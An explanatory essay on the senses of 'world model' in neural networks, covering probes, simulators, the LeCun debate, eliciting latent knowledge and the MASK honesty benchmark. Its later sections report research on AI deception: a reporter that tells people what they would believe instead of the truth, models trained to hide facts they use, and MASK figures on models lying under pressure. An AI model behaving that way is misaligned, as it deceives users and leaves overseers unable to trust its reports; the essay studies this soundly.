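| Environment | Any sequence of actions | Observations | Would L from cell 0 cause a bump? |
| Agent | Any sequence of observations | Actions | What will the walker do after a bump? |
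| Joint | Only the history so far | Actions and observations as they will actually occur | What will the rest of the transcript look like? |

A joint model gives the probability P(a, o | h) that action a and observation o come next after a history h. To find out what a particular action would lead to, one can divide by the probability that the agent takes it:

P(o | a, h) = P(a, o | h) / P(a | h)

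This works only for actions the agent sometimes takes. If a walker always goes right, the probability of L is zero and the formula for L becomes 0/0. Even a perfect joint model of this walker contains no information about what L would do. Baltieri and colleagues mark such questions with a special "unsupported" symbol. They prove that a joint model fully determines the environment model for actions the agent might take, but doesn't determine it for any others.

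A joint model can also be much simpler than a full environment model. In one of their examples, the environment contains a hidden coin. Action 0 tosses the coin again, and action 1 leaves it alone. After either action, the agent gets a noisy reading of the coin. If each reading is right 90 percent of the time, the probability of heads is 0.9 after one reading of heads, about 0.988 after two readings of heads from the same toss, and about 0.999 after three. An agent could leave the coin alone any number of times, so a full environment model has to distinguish infinitely many belief states. But if the actual agent always tosses the coin again after leaving it alone once or twice, a joint model needs only five states. A five-state structure in a network trained on this agent's behaviour is therefore not a full model of the coin.

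Text is mostly a record of what people did and what happened next, so language models are trained to predict actions and outcomes together. This is a different task from predicting what a given action would do. A trained network gives some probability to any sentence, including one about an action that nobody in its training data took, but the data constrain that prediction only through what the network has generalised from other cases.

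Records can be misleading even about common actions if they leave out what the agent knew. Suppose people push a door only when they can see that it is unlocked, and their reports never mention the lock. In every report, pushing the door opens it. A model that predicts these reports correctly will also predict that the door opens for someone who pushes it without checking the lock, even if the door is locked half the time.

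This limitation is less severe for a language model than for an observer of one walker. Its training data come from millions of people who made different choices in similar situations, and many texts state what an action would do. A manual may say that opening the oven early will make the cake sink, even if no text describes anyone doing so. Zhu adds that next-token prediction can teach several skills, depending on what comes first in the text. Predicting what a character does next is practice in choosing actions. Predicting the result of an action is practice in modelling the environment, and completing "The vase lay in pieces because Ana had" is practice in inferring an action from its result. Language models could therefore learn environment models, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that they will.

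### Do general agents have to contain an environment model?

Achieving many different goals requires more of a system than predicting text does. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, observing how an agent would act for different goals is enough to work out an approximate transition model of its environment. They use "world model" in the reinforcement-learning sense and explicitly exclude representations of only the current state.

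The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and chooses actions without randomness. Its goals are sequences of up to n subgoals, such as "reach cell 0, then cell 4", or a choice between such sequences. For each of these goals, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in each recovered transition probability P is then at most

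√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| True probability P | Longest goal n | Failure rate δ | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.015 |

Even an agent that often fails must contain accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. The last row shows that this information may be poor for rare events, since the error can be larger than the probability itself. The error bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen, as in the ordinary corridor.

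The proof relies on offering the agent a choice. Suppose the floor in cell 2 is slippery, so R from there succeeds with an unknown probability. A tester can give the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can begin with L and then succeed at most k times in 100 tries at R from cell 2, or it can begin with R and then succeed more than k times. A capable agent picks the option that is more likely to succeed. If R succeeds 70 percent of the time, the agent's first move switches from R to L when the tester raises k to about 70. The tester can estimate the probability from the value of k at the switch, without seeing any activations.

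An agent with a single goal never has to make such choices. The policy "always go right" is optimal in the ordinary corridor, but also in one with 50 cells, one where R fails four times out of ten, and one where L sends the walker back to cell 0. Nobody can tell from the policy which of these corridors the agent is in. Richens and colleagues also prove that it may be impossible to recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that succeeds only at goals for its next step.

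They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models still had low average errors, and these fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act randomly and can't see the full state.

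Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path to general agents", but their theorem is about what an agent's policy determines, whatever the training method. Model-free training could still produce a general agent, which would contain a model that nobody had built. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that the agent uses this model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for every state and goal would meet the theorem's conditions without simulating anything.

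The theorem applies to a language model only if the model can reliably achieve many long goals in an environment that fits the assumptions. In that case, we can work out from the model's behaviour how actions change that environment. Writing fluently about the environment or succeeding at one familiar task doesn't meet this condition.

### Looking ahead inside a network

Researchers have to look at a network's activations to find out whether it considers future steps. The best-known case in a language model is a rhyming line that Claude planned to end with "rabbit". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature before the model began the line, and it ended the line with "habit" instead. When they inserted a "green" feature, the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

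But planning a line of verse hardly requires an environment model, because when the language model acts by adding a word, the result is just the same text plus that word. The experiment is good evidence that next-token predictors can look ahead in their own writing, but much weaker evidence that they can predict how something outside the text would respond.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the transformer in the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the tree search that normally accompanies it. In positions where the network rated a single line of play as best, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 percent accuracy. Changing the activations at the square where that later move would end disturbed the network's choice of its immediate move far more than changing those at most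 other squares. The network thus represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one, though this doesn't show that it computes every position in between.

The evidence is more complete for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues (2025) examined an agent whose designers had given it no environment model. Using probes, they could read the routes along which it would later move and push boxes from its activations. These plans developed over several internal steps, and the agent solved more puzzles when given extra steps. When the researchers edited the plans, the agent followed the edited routes. They compare its planning to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

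The chess network and the Sokoban agent both learned tasks that are hard to do well without looking ahead. Other networks can do their tasks without it, as the taxi network usually did by using its goal compass. We therefore can't assume that a language model looks ahead just because its answers lead to sensible results.

### Language models as simulators

Researchers can also ask a language model directly what an action would do. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models the history of a text-based environment and an agent's next action, and asked them to write the environment's response. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the real response exactly, including whether the task was complete.

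| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments (SciWorld) | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventures (TextWorld) | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| Calls to software tools (StableToolBench) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 48.9% |

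Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model from 2025, simulated household tasks fairly well when given three examples. But a much smaller model did better in every environment after training on tens of thousands of recorded runs. Part of the difference comes from learning each environment's exact wording, especially in the text adventures, where several sentences can describe the same state. The household and science tasks were also easier to simulate because the model received a full description of the starting state. It didn't have to guess what was in a closed drawer, whereas a model simulating a shop has to make up the search results.

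The researchers conclude that language models have "internal latent dynamics", but they measured only the models' outputs, which don't show whether the activations represent the drawer and its contents.

Models have been worse at predicting the effects of actions from pictures. In *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?*, Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick the image that would result from an action. The wrong options showed the result of a different action or a different starting state, so recognising a plausible image wasn't enough. On a navigation task with several steps, the best model in the main comparison scored 43.8 percent, and people scored 90.0 percent. For simple physical events, four of the models improved by at most about 4 points when Gao and colleagues counted only cases where the model had perceived the starting state correctly, so misreading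 the picture explains little of the failure. Newer models in the same study scored 81 to 85 percent on a driving task where GPT-4o had scored 60, and all of these models are now at least a year old.

Small errors matter more in a long simulation. If errors were independent, a simulator that was right about each step 77 percent of the time would get ten steps in a row right only 7 percent of the time. *From Word to World* tested long simulations by letting agents carry out whole tasks inside the fine-tuned simulator, then replaying their actions in the real environment. It divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked directly in the real environment. With the Qwen simulator, the average ratio was 0.96 for household tasks but 0.67 for online shopping. Starting the shopping simulations with real search results raised the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o,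 from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The simulator's reliability also depended on whose actions it had learned from. It was trained on GPT-4o's runs and was less reliable for weaker agents, which took actions that GPT-4o rarely would. In a separate experiment with science tasks, a simulator trained only on GPT-4o's runs had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four agents, none of them GPT-4o-mini, raised this to 0.81. One would expect this if the simulator had learned the joint process of one agent and its environment. But the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the mixture included its own runs.

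An imperfect simulator can still help an agent avoid mistakes that it can't undo. In the online shop, paying ends the task, so the researchers let agents simulate the purchase first and go ahead only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7 to 33.3 percent and GPT-5's from 51.0 to 53.3 percent. The simulator had trained on 70,000 recorded runs of the shop, which gave it information that the agents lacked, so it could have helped even if they had already considered the consequences of buying.

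## What goes wrong when the two senses are confused?

The shop simulator predicts the result of a purchase, while Othello-GPT represents the current board. Researchers call both world models, so people can mistake evidence about one sense for evidence about the other. CNIL (2026), the French data-protection authority, notes that the definition is disputed, and the best-known argument about language models mixes the two senses.

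### Do language models have world models?

Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI, which has raised 1.03 billion dollars to build an alternative to language models. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, he defined a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and predicts the outcome in an abstract form. Some agents use such a model to find actions that complete a task. Others map the current state straight to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions", and LeCun puts agents built on language models in this group. He uses the term in its predictive sense, but narrowly, since he excludes video generators.

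On the other side, Quanta Magazine names Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Chris Olah as experts who think a language model must contain something like Craik's small-scale model of reality. People usually cite Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as evidence, and that is an epistemic world model. LeCun and these experts can therefore both be right, and to that extent they disagree only about what "world model" means.

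| Claim | Sense | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents built on language models can't imagine the effect of actions (LeCun) | Predictive | Predictions of what different actions would do |
| Language models don't "know" facts (LeCun, in a press paraphrase) | Epistemic | Truth probes, implanted claims, consistency between answers and choices |
| Othello-GPT has a world model (Li, Hopkins and colleagues) | Epistemic | Probes of the board and edits to it |
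| Language models have "bags of heuristics" instead of world models (Quanta Magazine) | Epistemic, with a demand for coherence | Behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and the rules inside the network |
| General agents contain world models (Richens and colleagues) | Predictive | An agent's choices between long goals |

The second row comes from The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. It doesn't follow from the first row, because a map can record facts without simulating anything. Financial Express' *Why AI Godfather, Yann LeCun, is making a billion-dollar gamble* confuses the two senses. It describes a world model as an internal simulator of cause and effect, but also claims that language models "lack any concept of physical reality". The studies of colour, place and plausibility would be evidence against that claim even if language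 models had no simulator.

*Beyond LLMs*, an interview that otherwise draws the distinction well, makes the opposite mistake. It explains that a model-free system can have a rich representation of the world, but adds that it can't plan, search or simulate. This confuses what the designers built with what the network learned. The Sokoban agent was built without an environment model but still formed plans.

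Some of the disagreement is about facts. If LeCun means that language models can't predict the effects of actions, he is wrong about at least some text environments, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could usually predict what would happen in the simulated household tasks. He has a better case if he means that agents don't usually make such predictions before they act, or that the predictions are poor for physical events. The evidence on pictures supports him, though it is about a year old.

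There is also a real disagreement about coherence. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, accepts that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the linear-probe result and failed. But she thinks a world model should also be abstract and easy to use, and she doubts that a network made of local rules could adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She concludes that there isn't yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. Her standard is stricter than Li and colleagues', so she can accept their evidence and still reject the label. Researchers don't need to agree on a definition to test whether such a network could adapt to the larger board.

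Quanta Magazine illustrates incoherence with the taxi network, whose performance "cratered" after a small disruption. This happened to the networks trained on shortest paths but not to the one trained on random walks, and Beckmann and colleagues later found an accurate map in that one. A finding about one network can't be assumed to hold for another with the same architecture, let alone for language models in general.

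LeCun's argument about data doesn't directly concern either sense. He calculates that a language model trains on about 3 × 10¹³ tokens of 3 bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and two million optic-nerve fibres carrying one byte a second each would deliver 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes in that time. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he grants that language models handle sequences of symbols well but thinks they will never reach real intelligence. The calculation supports that forecast only weakly, because what the eye receives changes little from one moment to the next, so equal numbers of bytes needn't contain equal amounts of information about the world. We also can't determine from the total which facts a learner could get from text alone.

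### Looking inside IRIS and DIAMOND

A reinforcement-learning researcher who builds a predictive environment model knows where the model is and what it does, but not how it represents the environment. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) examined two such models with methods that others had used on language models.

One was IRIS, which compresses each frame of an Atari game into 16 tokens and uses a transformer to predict the tokens of later frames. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022) introduced IRIS and an agent that learned by playing in the frames it predicted. After two hours of real play per game, the agent's average score across 26 games was slightly above the human level, though it beat humans in only 10 of them. The other model, DIAMOND, generates frames by diffusion, starting from noise and removing it step by step.

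Zhang recorded the activations of both models for 10,000 frames each of Breakout and Pong, and took the true positions and scores from the games' memory. These are the best R² values for Breakout:

| What the probe reads | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, linear probe | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
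| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

A negative R² means that the probe did worse than always guessing the average. The near-perfect results for the paddle and the score are the least informative in the table, because a linear probe can read both from the pixels. Neither counts as a learned world model under Li and colleagues' definition.

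The ball is more interesting, but the comparison with pixels may make the models look better than they are. If only the ball were lit, its horizontal position would be a simple weighted sum of the pixels. The pixel probe scored far below zero on new frames, which suggests that, with thousands of inputs, it partly overfitted its training data. In IRIS, the part that compresses single frames already gave an R² of 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer, which predicts what happens next, raised this only to 0.85. So most of what the probe found comes from compressing single frames, not from prediction. Zhang suggests that the transformer specialises in how things change over time, which probes of single frames can't fully show. Predicting the next frame requires information about which way the ball is moving, and Zhang probed only for its position.

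Zhang's results for DIAMOND depended heavily on the layer and the type of probe. A linear probe did worse than guessing in the early layers, reached 0.81 at the narrowest point of the network and fell to −0.27 in a later layer, where a nonlinear probe still reached 0.91. Someone who tried only a linear probe on that later layer would have concluded that this accurate simulator no longer represented the ball. In Pong, a linear probe on the same layer reached 0.95.

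Zhang then edited the activations in IRIS's fifth layer along the probes' directions and measured how much the predicted tokens changed. Larger edits produced larger changes, with correlations of at least 0.96, and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because Zhang reports no comparison with edits along random directions, which might have had the same effect. Zhang also didn't check whether moving the ball to the left in the activations moved it to the left in the next frame. The edits to Othello-GPT were far more convincing because they changed the predicted moves in the way the rules require.

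Good predictions therefore don't guarantee a readable state. A value-equivalent model doesn't even have to retain the full state, since it can leave out whatever doesn't affect reward. IRIS and DIAMOND probably represent the ball in some form, but researchers needed probes to find this out and will need better edits to learn how the models use that representation.

### The diamond in the vault

Even if researchers knew that an accurate predictor represented something important, they would still need a way to get that information out of it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this problem with an imaginary security system that protects a diamond.

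The system is a model-based reinforcement-learning agent. Its predictor takes the camera's recent pictures and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs a prediction of the camera's video. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the agent searches for actions that score well. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might end with a thief replacing the diamond with a fake or putting a picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look perfect.

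Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense "know" about the tampering, or it couldn't predict what the camera will show. They propose adding a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. They hope it will also answer honestly in scenes people can't judge.

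Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator would find the diamond's coordinates and check whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* uses only the proposed actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

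| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief leaves a convincing fake | What looks like the diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

People can label only scenes like the first two, where the reporters give the same answers, so training does not favor the translator. If some labels are wrong, training favors the simulator. For example, if people were fooled in 10 of 1,000 training scenes, the translator's answers would differ from 10 labels, while the simulator's would match them all.

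More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a way around any set of sensors. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it. They look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe one plausible case in which it produces the human simulator. For these cases, they assume that the predictor reasons with a network of variables linked by probabilities. They admit that this is unrealistic, but argue that a method that fails in such a simple case is unlikely to be safe in a messier one.

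Their premise that the predictor represents the tampering is plausible but not guaranteed. A predictor needs to represent only what affects the video. If a fake diamond will look the same as the real one for as long as the camera runs, the predictor might learn that certain actions leave the picture unchanged, without representing the swap. In that case, even a perfect translator could not extract information about the swap from the predictor.

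### Where the problem stands now

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress on a solution or know clearly why the problem was hard. In 2026 there is still no general solution, but there is a more precise account of the difficulty. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the agent itself considers y at least as likely as any alternative:

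Pr_A(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | o) for every possible value ŷ

Here Pr_A is the agent's own probability distribution, and o is what the agent observes. If the agent assigns probability 0.6 to the diamond being real, "yes" is the honest answer even if the diamond is fake.

One theorem shows that for a capable enough agent with enough information, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones. Even so, two further theorems show how rewarding correct answers can fail to train honesty. If the evaluators, whether people or programs, make mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answer.

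The second theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that the bad outcome is possible, not that it is likely, and it covers only training methods that do not favour one equally capable agent over another. A method that rewarded something inside the network, or that happened to favour simpler reporters, could fall outside the theorem. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback. They also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This sets aside the problem of mapping an AI's model of the world onto a human's, which the Alignment Research Center calls the core difficulty in *ARC's first technical report*.

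Experimenters have made more progress on cases where they know the answer. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model adapted its replies to a female user but, when asked, claimed not to know the user's gender. The most effective way to uncover such secrets was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which requires no access to the activations. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to report what the first one leaves out. These methods could be useful for auditing, but researchers can check the results only because they planted the secrets, and nobody knows the right answer in the vault example.

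*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead describes telling the model during training how good the current evaluator is, over a range of quality, and then, in use, asking for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model extending the pattern beyond any evaluator seen in training, and there are no labels from an ideal evaluator to confirm that it has. The Alignment Research Center now works mainly on mechanistic explanations of what networks do. In *Returning to ARC*, its executive director calls using them to detect misalignment "an ambitious bet".

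### Testing whether a model lies

Researchers at Anthropic count eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, in contrast to problems such as deception, which have public benchmarks like MASK. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) is designed to separate honesty from accuracy. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia is inaccurate but honest when it says so. It lies if it contradicts its own belief in order to mislead someone.

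MASK has 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent. The test has three steps:

1. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to say something false. It might have to write a press statement for an organisation that would benefit from a lower figure.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the same claim neutrally, three times. For yes-or-no claims, they add two indirect questions.
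3. Another language model works out which answer each reply commits to, and a program compares the answer under pressure with the neutral ones.

If the neutral answers are inconsistent, MASK records that the model has no belief about the claim, and nothing it says counts as a lie. Evasive replies under pressure don't count as lies either. Ren and colleagues tested 30 widely used models, all from early 2025 or before. Some of the results were:

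| Model | Honest | Lied | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 23.0% |

Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but scored lower for honesty (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation comes from how MASK scores honesty. The score is 100 percent minus the share of lies, so a model doesn't lose points for being evasive or having no consistent belief. Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4, but the Llama model was evasive or had no consistent belief in 73 percent of cases. When Ren and colleagues left out the cases without a belief, the correlation between honesty and computing power stayed negative but became weaker. It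 disappeared on a stricter version of the score, in which a model had to avoid lying in ten attempts. The results support the claim that bigger models aren't more honest, but are weaker evidence that they are more dishonest.

Two checks suggest that MASK's automatic verdicts are reasonable. People who labelled 150 examples by hand agreed with the verdicts 86.4 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the verdicts in 83.6 percent of the clear cases. Many of the lies depended on the prompt, since an instruction to be honest raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 points.

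All this depends on the neutral answers being beliefs. Ren and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that language models form internal "world models", including Othello-GPT's representation of the board and the Llama-2 models' representations of places and dates. That is a poor argument, because representing a board or a city's coordinates isn't yet believing a claim. MASK's own consistency questions provide better support, as do experiments like Smolin and Wilder's, in which capable models' answers and choices were consistent with a single degree of belief.

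The consistency questions still can't detect a model that hides its beliefs even in neutral conversations. One of Cywiński and colleagues' models would deny its secret every time, so MASK would record either no belief or a false one, and detect no lie. The human simulator poses the same problem, since a reporter that always answers as people expect is perfectly consistent.

A further difficulty is that MASK builds the intent to mislead into its scenarios and doesn't test whether the model has it. One of its six types of scenario asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods. As with the flat-earth newsletter, the model may contradict its belief only because it is writing in the voice of the draft's author. Ren and colleagues left out obviously fictional examples to reduce this problem. A reader of a MASK score still has to decide whether writing a false press statement on request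 is the same kind of act as deceiving the person who asked for it.

### Which evidence supports which claim?

A researcher who reports that a model "has a world model" could mean any of the four claims below, and each one needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Common false inference |
|---|---|---|
| "It has the concept" | A pattern that responds to the same property across wordings, that a probe couldn't read as well from the raw input or word statistics, and that changes the output as expected when edited | A probe can read the property, so the model uses it |
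| "It tracks the situation" | Readings that change correctly after each event, including events the text only implies, and edits to the stored situation that change later answers accordingly | The model answers correctly, so it keeps a running record |
| "It believes the claim" | A state or a pattern of choices that follows the truth where likely text and common opinion differ, stays consistent across related claims and guides unrelated tasks | The model writes the sentence or gives it a high probability, so it believes it |
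| "It can simulate actions" | Correct predictions for different actions from the same starting state, including actions that are rare in the training data, and over several steps if the claim is about planning | The model represents the current state, so it can predict what an action would do |
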